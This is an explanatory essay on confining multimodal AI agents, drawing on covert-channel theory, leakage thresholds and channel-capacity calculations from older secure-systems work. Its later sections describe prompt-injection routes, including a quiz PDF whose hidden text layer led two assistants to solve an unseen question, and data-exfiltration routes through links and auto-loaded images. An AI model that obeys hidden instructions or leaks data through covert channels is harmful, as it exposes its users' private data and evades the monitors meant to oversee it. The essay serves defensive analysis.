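# Whether Multimodal AI Agents Can Be Confined Against Hidden Instructions and Data Leakage

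## What does it mean to confine a multimodal agent?

A multimodal agent is an AI model that takes in text, images, sound or screens and acts through tools over many steps. People use such agents to write software, answer mail, fill in web forms and look things up. This work usually requires access to private files, accounts and messages, and the agent also reads a lot of material written by strangers. Confinement, a term from computer security, means running a program so that it cannot pass the data it receives to anyone but its caller. An agent also needs protection from hidden instructions, which are text, images or sound in outside material that the agent treats as commands and its user does not notice. An outsider may be able to steer the agent with them. Attacks that place instructions in what an agent reads are called prompt injection, whether or not the instructions are hidden.

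Computer scientists posed the confinement problem about half a century before multimodal agents existed. They advised closing whatever paths out of a program they could find and limiting how much data could flow along the rest.

### Lampson's customer, service and owner

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a shared computer on which one program, the customer, calls another, the service, and gives it data to process. A third party, the owner, supplied the service. If the service computes payroll, for example, the customer must give it salaries that the owner should not know. Lampson assumed that ordinary access control already works, so the service can read only what the customer gives it. The service may still do the job badly, but then the customer can show the wrong results and claim restitution. If the service leaks the data to its owner, there will generally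 be no sign that anything happened.

One of Lampson's examples is the bill for using a service. The service's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the customer cannot block it. If the service sets the amount, it can raise or lower the charge slightly to encode some of the customer's data, while keeping the charge plausible to the customer. An owner who knows the code can then read the data from the bill. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

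He listed seven such leaks and sorted their channels into three kinds. Storage channels are anything the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later, such as a permanent file, a temporary file, or the lock that stops two programs from opening the same file at once. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". In his example, a service changes the system load by varying how much it computes and how often it reads or writes, and another program on the same machine observes the change in performance.

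Millen recounts in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that security researchers later came to call storage channels covert as well, and to treat unauthorized information hidden in permitted messages as a separate subject, information hiding. For agents, the most useful definition is the broadest, in which a covert channel is any path that carries information in violation of the security policy.

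Lampson's rules assume that a confined program is memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise, it could store a customer's data and reveal it when the owner next calls. If the program is memoryless, total isolation is enough to confine it, meaning that it calls no other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even opening a file requires a call to the supervisor, the core of the operating system. An ordinary page swap is in effect a supervisor call too, and his own examples had shown that such calls can leak data.

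The transitivity rule is looser and lets the confined program call others if each is either trusted or itself confined. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. Under the masking rule, the caller determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The bill is one of these channels, so customers would write their own invoices, as Lampson pointed out they do with industrial purchase orders. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor may refuse the job. Under the enforcement rule, the supervisor holds the program to what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic.

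Enforcement may take a lot of resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage. They could limit the capacity of the covert channels (the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably). He also conceded that nobody was likely to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is a serious limitation, because a supervisor can mask only the channels that somebody has thought of.

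### Measuring a leak

The unit for such a bound comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so one toss of a fair coin yields one bit. Entropy extends the idea to uneven odds. If an outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy of the whole experiment is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

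This is 1 bit for the fair coin. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is about 0.47 bits, because always guessing heads is rarely wrong. For a two-headed coin, it is zero.

A leak involves two quantities, the secret and whatever the outsider observes. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and signals the result with a lamp. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the lamp reduces an observer's uncertainty about the coin:

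I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the lamp. A lamp that is always right conveys one bit per toss. A lamp that flashes without regard to the coin conveys nothing, however busily it flashes. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, at random, it conveys 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. Capacity is the largest mutual information per use that any choice of odds for the input can produce, and Shannon proved that a sender who codes across many uses can come as close to it as desired with almost no errors.

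This is the theory behind Lampson's remark that a signal sent through system load will arrive "no matter how small the effects" on performance, provided they are not zero. Noise slows a leak but does not stop it. If the lamp is wrong 49 times in 100, barely better than chance, each flash still carries about 0.0003 bits, so some 440,000 flashes would in principle be enough to send a 128-bit encryption key.

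The same arithmetic applies to the bill. If the format allows 1,024 different amounts, one bill carries at most ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A year of monthly bills carries at most 120 bits. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives the general bound as the capacity of the channel times the number of messages. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department's evaluation guidelines specified, in bits per second, what rate counted as high.

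*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies mutual information to agents. It treats egress, meaning everything an agent sends out of its environment, as an instance of Lampson's problem. Metere observes that one bit can always escape because an agent can either send a message or not send it. The practical aim is therefore a low residual capacity, meaning the capacity that remains after a defence. Metere estimates this as the mutual information between the bits a test program hides and the bits a receiver recovers. Such an estimate covers only the hiding methods someone tried, so it has the same difficulty Lampson had with listing channels.

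### From a sealed box to a working agent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied confinement to AI in an early paper, *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012). It considered a hypothetical superintelligent program in a restricted environment and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm the program could do while still letting people benefit from it. According to Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the earlier paper also ranked levels of communication by how much information they let through, introduced "safe questions" to put to the program, and proposed a way of communicating that would be safe against steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking content. It addressed social engineering too, in which the program manipulates the people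 around it.

Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general readers, restates Lampson's four rules as laws of confinement. It describes a covert channel that Lampson did not think of, in which an AI signals by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Yampolskiy thought long-term, secure confinement was unlikely and hoped mainly to give researchers more time.

Isolating a machine also makes it less useful. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a contained machine as one in which neither the computation nor any output encodes or entails a leak of classified information. It also discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a machine cut off from all information about the real world cannot help with any real-world problem. The agents now in use are far less isolated than that, and their users want them to read widely and act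 on what they read.

An agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists files. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message for the user.

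An agent that operates a screen works in much the same loop. In the set-up that OpenAI's *Computer use* describes for developers, the model receives a screenshot and returns clicks, scrolling or typing. The harness performs these actions and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model returns no more actions. A screenshot can contain up to about ten million pixels. It may show the user's mail, a website's text and an advertisement side by side, and the pixels don't reliably show who wrote which part.

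### How well the 1973 roles fit

Lampson's cast carries over to the agent roughly as follows.

| Lampson's setting | Multimodal agent |
|---|---|
| Customer, who calls the service and supplies the data | User, who sets the task and grants access |
| Service | Agent: the model, its harness and its tools |
| Owner, who must not learn the data | Outsider, who may write what the agent reads and receive what it sends |
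| Supervisor | Sandbox or monitor around the agent |
| Bill | Messages, form entries, web requests and files that the task requires |

The outsider only partly matches Lampson's owner, who supplied the service and could have built the leak into it. An outsider on the web typically did not build the agent and has to gain influence over it while it runs. In the literal sense, the owner is the company that operates the model, since every prompt goes to its servers. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that surrounds an unmodified agent. It treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Running the model inside the sandbox would make this assumption unnecessary.

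Agents do not meet Lampson's precondition, because they have memory. OpenAI keeps requests stateless, so the server need not retain the conversation between them, but the Codex harness sends the conversation so far with each new request, or a compacted version when it grows too long. Something the agent read early in a task can therefore affect what it sends much later. Wiping the memory after every step would meet the precondition but make long tasks impossible. Wiping it between tasks or users is feasible, and the only loss is the convenience of an assistant that remembers earlier tasks.

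Transitivity is hard to guarantee because the sandbox that Bolin describes applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that users attach from other suppliers, usually through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own guardrails. An agent that calls one of them is a confined program calling an unconfined one, and the user may have no good grounds for trusting that tool.

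A deeper mismatch is that the data an agent reads can change what it does. In Lampson's setting, the service may be malicious from the start, but the customer's salary figures do not make it malicious. David C explains the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can keep commands and data apart, and programmers who use that separation properly prevent SQL injection, in which a web form's input runs as a database command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the units of text it processes, and predicts the next one. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text arrive in the same sequence. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy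 of older security writing, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority for them. His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, and he says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

Masking requires a customer who can work out the correct output beforehand. In Schroeder de Witt's version of the billing story, the customer cannot do this, because the billing routine sits inside a complicated proprietary program that she can neither inspect nor run. She can check only that the charge looks about right, so she can no longer mask the channel while keeping the service useful, and the bound on leakage is her only remaining guarantee. (He also argues that even a very small leak may do great harm if the sender chooses what to leak.) Users of learned agents are usually in the same position, because such agents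 have no complete specification of how they should behave. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agents' code on Linux, likewise observes that the system generates the agent's behaviour as it runs, so its operator must be able to tighten the restrictions during the run.

Asking the user for confirmation restores a little masking. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask before it sends sensitive data, unless the user has already approved that specific use, and it counts typing such data into a form as transmission, even before the form is submitted. A user who reads and approves a message controls what it openly states. But the agent chose when to send it and which of many equally suitable wordings to use, and a user who finds the message reasonable cannot tell whether those choices depended on something confidential.

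### Instructions in, data out

Hidden instructions and data leakage are often two parts of the same attack, in which the instructions enter the agent and data leaves it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this in terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. *Sandlock* locates the danger in any context that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any of the three stops the theft, but a legitimate step in an agent's work often needs all of them, so a sandbox around a single process cannot solve the problem.

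Hidden instructions and data leakage can also occur separately. An injected instruction may have the agent delete files without sending anything, and an agent may leak data through its own error with no attacker in the input. Still, a defender has to enforce a similar rule against both, as US government specialists recognized long before language models. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) tied covert channels to whatever policy a system enforces on the flow of information. The analyst looks for illicit ways to output data from a more secret level to a less secret one if the policy protects secrecy, or to input data from a less trusted level to a more trusted one if it protects integrity.

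Gligor's example is an accounts-payable program that prints the names of payees on signed cheques. A trusted user starts the program, but its code is untrusted and may contain a Trojan horse, a hidden function that works for someone else. The Trojan horse sends a permitted message to a process at a lower level of trust. This opens a covert channel in the other direction, through which an untrusted user sends the Trojan horse instructions, and the program prints cheques for people the company does not owe. An agent is easier to attack because the attacker needs neither a Trojan horse nor a covert channel to give it instructions. It reads outside material as part of its job and may treat text in that material as orders.

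In the guide, Gligor also thought it pointless to look for covert channels in systems that let each user, and therefore each program acting for that user, decide what to release. A Trojan horse in such a system can send data out through ordinary requests. So can an agent that has its user's full authority and an open internet connection. Attackers have reason to use covert channels only after someone has set a policy on where data may go and closed the ordinary routes that violate it.

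Hempel and colleagues combine integrity and secrecy in one test for what an agent may release. An effect, meaning anything the agent does that others could observe, is authorised only if every value in it comes from a trusted source (integrity) and all its data is cleared for the destination (secrecy). They separate authorisation from confinement, which they define more narrowly than Lampson does. In their sense, confinement means that nothing leaves except through the monitor and nothing the monitor refuses becomes visible outside. Under their assumptions, they guarantee confinement even against a fully hostile agent. They do not guarantee authorisation, partly because a user's intent can rarely be spelled out in advance, and partly because a monitor at the boundary cannot trace a value that the agent has deliberately disguised. They also leave covert channels out of scope, so a message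 that the monitor rightly releases could still carry hidden information.

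## How were covert channels measured, and what leakage was accepted?

The US Defense Department wanted computers that could hold data at several levels of secrecy and serve users with different clearances. It published a standard for judging them, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in August 1983 and adopted a slightly revised version across the department in December 1985. The criteria rank systems in four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest). From class B2 upwards, developers had to search for covert channels, estimate each one's maximum rate and document the results. At B2 the search covered only storage channels. B3 added timing channels, in which one program signals to another by changing how long something takes, and A1, the top class, required formal methods.

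### The limits and the reasons for them

In *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short section of the criteria, the department classed any leakage rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It did not seem right to call a computer secure if data could leak from it as fast as a common device normally output data.

Covert channels slower than 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Every multilevel system has some slow channels deep in its design, and slowing them further often slows the system for legitimate users too. For the same reason, the department accepted that some systems would keep channels faster than 1 bit per second. Wherever possible, it wanted systems to be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. Auditing need not hurt performance, and administrators could use the records to detect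 and deal with a serious leak.

These reasons concern the cost of defence and the speed of terminals, not what an outsider could do with the data. A channel running at just under 1 bit per second carries about 86,000 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes. That is more than enough to hold every password an office uses, though it is only a small part of a large archive.

In the department's 1993 guide, Gligor conceded that the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy". The only bases he could find were the loss of performance, the judgement that most environments could tolerate 1 bit per second, and the comparison with terminals that were old by then.

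### Finding the channels

A rate limit helps only with channels that somebody has found. Gligor describes a covert channel as a variable inside the trusted part of the system, together with operations that let the sender change it and the receiver notice the change. The analyst has to find all such combinations.

In 1983, Kemmerer proposed the shared resource matrix, a method for finding covert channels. The analyst draws a table with a row for each operation that programs can request and a column for each variable that programs can affect or observe through those operations. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the variable and M if it modifies the variable, then adds indirect reads. If an operation reads x, and the system sets x according to y, the operation also reveals something about y, so it gets an R in y's column.

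A column that contains both letters may indicate a channel if one process can modify the variable and another, which has no right to the first one's data, can read it. The analyst discards cases in which the two processes are already allowed to communicate, the receiver would learn nothing useful, or the sender and receiver are the same process, then looks for a realistic way to use each remaining case. In Unix, for example, several operations change the table of open files. Opening a file takes up an entry, and another program can detect this when the table is full. Starting a new process only raises a count in an existing entry, which gives the receiver no usable signal.

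The matrix's accuracy depends on the system description used to build it. Gligor compared two analyses of three variables in Secure Xenix, a Unix-like system built for multilevel security, one based on the reference manuals and the other on running an automated tool on the source code. The manual-based analysis missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Analyzing source code by hand is more thorough but slow, and one such method took two programmer-years for Secure Xenix.

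Other tools erred in the opposite direction, flagging every information flow in a specification that they could not prove legal. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, analysts still had 68 unproven formulas, of which 14 corresponded to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms. Analysts can eventually work through a long list of false alarms. Missing a channel is worse, because nobody then measures, slows or audits it.

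A search was also very likely to find covert channels. A first-hand account on the Multicians website describes a demonstration on Multics, an early time-sharing system, in which one process signalled to another through the system's handling of memory pages. The writer realized that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If one process can make another wait, the second can observe the wait.

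### Treating a computer as a channel

Once analysts had listed a system's covert channels, they needed the rate at which each could leak information. Millen's 1987 paper *Covert Channel Capacity* showed how to apply Shannon's information theory to a computer with several users. It divides time into trials, each ending when the receiver sees an output. The channel's input is everything the sender does during the trial, and the other users' activity during that time is treated as noise.

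Millen connected channel capacity to noninterference, a property that Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. One user does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first user's inputs would leave the second user's outputs unchanged. Millen proved that if the first user acts independently of everyone else, noninterference implies zero mutual information between the two, so a designer who can prove noninterference has no leakage rate to measure.

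A sender can interfere with a receiver without being able to pass it any information, as Millen showed with a machine that stores a single bit. Three users can each flip the bit and read it. The sender interferes with the receiver because an extra flip changes what the receiver sees. But if the third user is equally likely to make an even or an odd number of flips, and the receiver does not know which, the receiver learns nothing about the sender and the capacity is zero. If the receiver knows whether the third user's count is even or odd, the capacity is one bit per trial. If the receiver knows only that the count is even nine times in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits per trial, the same as for the lamp that is wrong one time in ten.

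A covert channel's capacity on a given machine depends on who else is using the machine and what the receiver knows about them. Evaluators therefore assumed the worst case. Gligor advised them to assume that the channel has no noise, only the sender and receiver are running, and the two lose no time coordinating. Other programs can cut the rate of a real channel by up to about 75 percent, but a defender cannot count on them running.

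### Counting messages

Millen published a method in 1989 for turning such a channel into a rate per second. It works by counting how many different messages a sender could transmit in a given time. A channel with two symbols shows how this works. Suppose that the sender can make the receiver wait either one tick or two, where a tick is the smallest unit of time the receiver can distinguish. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t ticks. Each of them begins either with the short symbol, which leaves t − 1 ticks for the rest, or with the long one, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

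N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. There are 5 possible messages of four ticks and 89 of ten ticks. For long messages, each extra tick multiplies the number by a nearly constant factor x. Substituting xᵗ for N(t) gives x² = x + 1, and the positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Choosing one of N(t) messages conveys log₂ N(t) bits, so the capacity is

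C = log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.694 bits per tick.

Moskowitz and Miller (1994), in *Simple Timing Channels*, work through this case and give the general rule. If the symbols take t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₖ ticks, the capacity is log₂ x, where x is the positive solution of

x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂) + … + x^(−tₖ) = 1.

The sender reaches the maximum by using the short symbol about 62 percent of the time. Using both symbols equally often would convey one bit every 1.5 ticks on average, or 0.667 bits per tick. Moskowitz and Miller also prove that the capacity of such a channel is always below one bit per tick, however many different delays the sender can produce. The precision of the receiver's clock therefore limits the leak, and some defences work by reducing that precision.

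### Two channels in Secure Xenix

In real systems the time needed to send a bit often depends on the bit before it, so the calculation involves four durations instead of two. Let a be the time to send a 1 after a 1, b a 0 after a 1, c a 1 after a 0, and d a 0 after a 0. The capacity is again log₂ x, and x is now the largest solution of

x^(−(a+d)) − x^(−a) − x^(−d) + 1 − x^(−(b+c)) = 0.

Gligor applied this to two channels in Secure Xenix, with timings from an IBM PS/2 Model 80. One channel uses the inode table, which lists the files in use and has a fixed size. A sender either fills the table or leaves room, and a receiver detects the difference by trying to open a file. Each bit takes 18 to 30 milliseconds, for a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. That is not high by the department's standard, but it is far more than the 1 bit per second the department considered generally acceptable.

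The upgraded directory channel exists because Unix, by convention, does not remove a directory that still contains files. A process at a low level of secrecy can try to remove a directory at a higher level, and the result reveals whether the directory is empty. Sending a 0 takes slightly less than half a second, and sending a 1 takes about three seconds. The guide gives the capacity as 0.512 bits per second.

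This figure appears to be an arithmetic error. The guide's solution, x = 1.00051598 per millisecond, satisfies the equation but corresponds to about 0.744 bits per second. The stated figure is also lower than the 0.572 bits per second given by the guide's cross-check, a simpler formula that assumes the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. A maximum cannot be lower than a rate the sender could achieve. The error makes no practical difference here because both the stated and corrected figures lie between 0.1 and 1, but it would matter for a channel close to a threshold.

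For the inode table, where the two symbols take similar times, the simple formula gives 47.28, almost the same as the full method. The results differ more when one symbol is much slower than the other. Defenders often create that situation by delaying only one outcome, so they need the full method to check their work.

Evaluators also measured each channel separately. A sender that can use several at once may be able to add their rates together, but the criteria did not require anyone to consider this. A hundred channels of just under 1 bit per second, each acceptable by itself, could in principle carry about as much as one channel at the terminal speed the department called high.

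### Closing channels

The surest remedy is to stop sharing whatever carries the signal. If each level of secrecy has its own fixed portion of memory, no program can detect how much memory a program at another level is using, but some portions stand idle while others are full. Some hardware, such as the bus that connects processors to memory, cannot be divided. Gligor notes that programs at different levels could take turns instead, but when every waiting program belongs to a different level, only one processor can work at a time. Other channels come from conventions that users depend on. Removing the directory channel would mean changing how Unix deletes directories, and existing programs may rely on the current behaviour.

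Steven Lipner had cited the high water mark rule as a solution for storage channels. Under this rule, any new file takes the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. In *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Saltzer (1975) replied that the rule could itself introduce a channel.

Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, also from 1975, addressed covert channels, which arise when a borrowed program modulates its use of resources. He traced them to how the program and its author observe time. A process that can observe only virtual time, which advances with its own activity rather than with real time, cannot detect that another program has slowed it down. Lipner expected that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but he thought closing covert channels would directly and unreasonably reduce performance.

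### Slowing channels

When a channel was impractical to close, designers could still slow it down. For example, many systems number processes in sequence, so a program can start two processes and tell from their numbers whether someone else started one in between. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can reduce the rate to a negligible level with negligible overhead.

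Delays work well on channels in which the sender signals by exhausting a resource. The designer delays only the error that a program gets when the resource has run out. Ordinary programs rarely get that error, so the delay barely slows them, but a sender has to trigger it repeatedly. Delays work less well when the receiver can read the signal from an operation that every program uses constantly, because slowing that operation slows every program.

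Fuzzy time made Lipner's idea practical by adding noise to every clock a process can consult, instead of replacing the clock. Hu developed it at the Digital Equipment Corporation for a secure version of the company's VAX system, whose fast hardware had created fast timing channels. Gligor reports a performance loss of only 5 to 6 percent.

This small loss did not bring complete protection. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted that a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second would remain, though he suggested countermeasures to close or reduce it. The department considered 100 bits per second high and 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) later returned to the idea in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, applying it to cloud computing, where customers who do not trust each other run virtual machines on the same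 hardware.

### Noise and waiting time

Adding noise can hurt honest users about as much as it hurts the attacker. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, worked this out for a database that keeps several copies of each record. When a user at a low level wants to update a record, everyone who holds a copy at a higher level votes, and the update goes through only if all of them agree. The low user learns the result but not who voted which way. A hidden program at a high level can signal with its vote. It sends a 1 by voting against the update, which always blocks it, and a 0 by voting in favour.

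The 1 always arrives correctly. The 0 arrives only if none of the n other users happens to vote against the update. If each of them does so with probability p, the 0 gets through with probability s = (1 − p)ⁿ. Information theorists call this a Z-channel, because only one of its two symbols can go wrong. Its capacity, in bits per vote, is

C = log₂(1 + s(1 − s)^((1−s)/s)).

The system could reduce the capacity by raising p, meaning that it blocks more updates at random. But when nobody is cheating, all n + 2 users must still agree, so an honest user needs 1/(1 − p)ⁿ⁺² attempts on average. Moskowitz and Kang plotted the case of 13 other users, for which the formulas give these values:

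| Chance p that a user blocks an update | Capacity (bits per vote) | Average attempts per successful update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 211 |

At p = 0.3, the leak is about 190 times slower and honest work is about 210 times slower. Multiplying capacity by the number of attempts gives about 0.7 to 1.1 bits in every row, so a cheat could send roughly one bit in the time an honest user needs to complete one update, however much noise the system adds. The defence reduces leakage per hour, but it hardly reduces total leakage if users have a fixed amount of work to finish and will wait as long as it takes.

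Noise doesn't always work this badly. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a device for sending messages from a low level to a high one. Such messages are permitted, but reliable delivery requires an acknowledgement, and the high side can encode data in how long it takes to reply. Their 1994 paper gives the example of a payroll program that sends a request to a secret pay record and then resets the hours each employee has worked. If the system blocks the acknowledgement, the program cannot check whether the request arrived, and it may erase the hours before anyone has been paid for them.

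The pump sits between the low side and the high side. It stores each message from the low side, acknowledges it and passes it on when the high side is ready. It delays each acknowledgement by a random time based on a moving average of the high side's recent reply times. The low side therefore slows down when the high side is slow, which is necessary to keep the pump's memory from overflowing, but this reveals only a noisy average instead of individual reply times. Moskowitz and Kang describe the pump as quasi-secure because it does not sacrifice performance when the two sides respond at about the same speed.

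### Auditing channels

The easiest approach was to leave a channel open, record its use and rely on the fear of discovery to deter people from using it. This works only if auditors can detect every use of the channel from the records without accusing innocent users. Gligor considered both requirements difficult, because covert messages are carried by operations that programs also use for ordinary work. One operation may serve several channels, and a sender can spread a message across them so that each appears to carry only noise. Even when auditors are sure that somebody used a channel, they generally cannot tell from the records what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it.

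The criteria required only that a system be able to audit its storage channels, so an administrator could leave the auditing off. Gligor thought this somewhat weakened the deterrent. Auditing may deter an employee who plants a Trojan horse, but an outsider who steers an agent from another country has less to fear from a log that someone reads a week later.

### Capacity and short messages

All of these limits are long-run rates. Moskowitz and Kang showed how far such a rate can mislead by describing a channel that has zero capacity and still delivers messages without error. Each use of the channel carries one bit. The first takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4, and each later use takes twice as long as the one before. After n uses, the sender has transmitted n bits in 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The capacity per tick is therefore

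C = lim n/(2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows.

The receiver nevertheless has 4 correct bits after 15 ticks, enough to reveal, for example, which of sixteen cities a company will expand into. A 64-bit key would take almost 600 years to leak, even at a billion ticks per second. The figure of zero therefore describes the danger to the key well but greatly understates the danger to the choice of city.

Counting bits per use avoids the problem in this case, because four uses at one bit each make four bits. But the same paper mentions a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Any average over a long enough period also gives this channel a capacity of zero, even though it has leaked 100 bits. Gligor's guide contains a similar warning about transient channels, which carry a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist.

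Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies what a system may leak in terms of the message's length in bits, the time it takes, and the percentage that arrives correctly. They asked whether anyone worried about a 10-bit message should care if it takes a second or a week to get out. Accuracy matters because a message may become harmless once enough of it is wrong. The data's owner can tighten the criterion as the data becomes more sensitive.

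They did not propose actual values or analyze the database example this way, so the criterion is best understood as a template for the owner to fill in. It does require the owner to decide which message must not get out, which a rate in bits per second does not. This matters for agents because much of what they handle is short, such as a password, a diagnosis, or a yes or no about a merger.

### Satellite images and encryption keys

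Gligor had made much the same point a year earlier with two examples. In the first, a system processes classified satellite images of crops, up to 10,000 for each application. Each image has 512 by 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits. If the system had a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the department called high, one image would take some 200 seconds to leak. In an hour an attacker would obtain at most 18 images, less than 0.2 percent of the total. To get many more, the attacker would have to keep the channel running for a long time and would probably be detected in an audit. Gligor considered the threat negligible and would have tolerated 10,000 bits per second or even more.

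In the second example, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for one login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, the level below which the department did not ask for auditing, leaks a key in less than 11 minutes. An eavesdropper can then use the key for almost the whole session, and an audit may well miss such a short leak. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes more than eight hours to leak and so expires before the leak is complete.

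The two limits differ by a factor of five million, entirely because of the data and how long it stays valuable. The key example is convincing, but the image example assumes that all the images are worth about the same. If an attacker wants one particular image out of the 10,000 and the hidden program can find it, 200 seconds is enough to leak it. Schroeder de Witt's point that a sender may choose what to leak applies here. Gligor himself noted that information about the source of the images might have a higher classification and need separate processing by trusted software.

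He also considered who could receive the data and how easily. A rate of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a machine that held only Secret and Top Secret material, if nothing could leak below the Secret level. Channels that depend on how the system schedules its processors can in theory reach 5 to 300 bits per second, but they are hard to use on a busy machine. He concluded that nobody could set the right limit while designing or certifying a system, because the limit depends on where the system will be used and for what. He advised making the delays adjustable so that administrators at each site could choose between speed and secrecy.

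### The requirement today

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, still includes covert-channel analysis. Under the entry, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organisation should identify the parts of its system's communications that could serve as covert storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional enhancements are to test which channels are exploitable, reduce their bandwidth to a given value, and measure the bandwidth of some of them while the system is in use.

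SC-31 has no fixed thresholds like the old ones of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second. Each organisation sets its own limit, as Gligor had recommended. The catalogue's standard baselines are sets of controls that organisations start from, according to how much harm a breach could do. None of them includes SC-31, not even the baseline for high-impact systems. An organisation therefore has to decide for itself that covert channels are worth analysing before it sets a limit.

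According to CSF Tools' guidance on the control, covert channel analysis makes sense when information might flow between security domains without authorisation. Its example is a system that contains export-controlled information and connects to networks the organisation does not control. An agent that reads a company's confidential files and browses the web closely fits that description.

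## How have hidden instructions got in and data got out?

Text that is invisible on the page can change what an AI assistant does. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two versions of a school algebra quiz that looked the same when printed, each with five questions, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. A PDF can store machine-readable text separately from what it displays, and the second version's text layer contained extra material. One item was an ordinary quadratic equation, presented as question 6. Others were instructions for any AI solving the quiz to identify itself, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*.

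Howard gave each version to Anthropic's assistant Claude and to Codex, in a fresh session each time, and asked for a complete answer sheet. With the first version, both solved only what was on the page. With the second, both also solved question 6 and noted that it was in the text layer but not on the printed quiz. Neither visibly complied with the odder requests. Codex wrote that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions", but it still solved the hidden problem.

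Howard ran each test only once, so his results can't be used to estimate how often this happens, and he could not see how either assistant processed the file. Still, the assistants rejected requests that looked odd and accepted one that looked like part of the job, a pattern attackers can exploit.

### Ways in and ways out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) popularised the warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The table lists the main ways instructions can enter such an agent and data can leave it.

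| Direction | Route | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| In | Page text a reader cannot see | A web page contains text too small or faint for people to notice, and the agent reads it with the rest. |
| In | Document layers | A file contains text that software extracts but that does not appear on the page. |
| In | Images | A picture contains faint writing that a model can read and people overlook. |
| In | Screenshots | An agent that works from pictures of the screen takes in everything on display, including text by strangers. |
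| In | Audio | A microphone picks up a command in sound that people cannot hear. |
| Out | Links | The agent writes a link with data in its address, and the data leaves when somebody clicks. |
| Out | Automatic image loading | An application fetches a picture from an address that contains data, and nobody has to click. |
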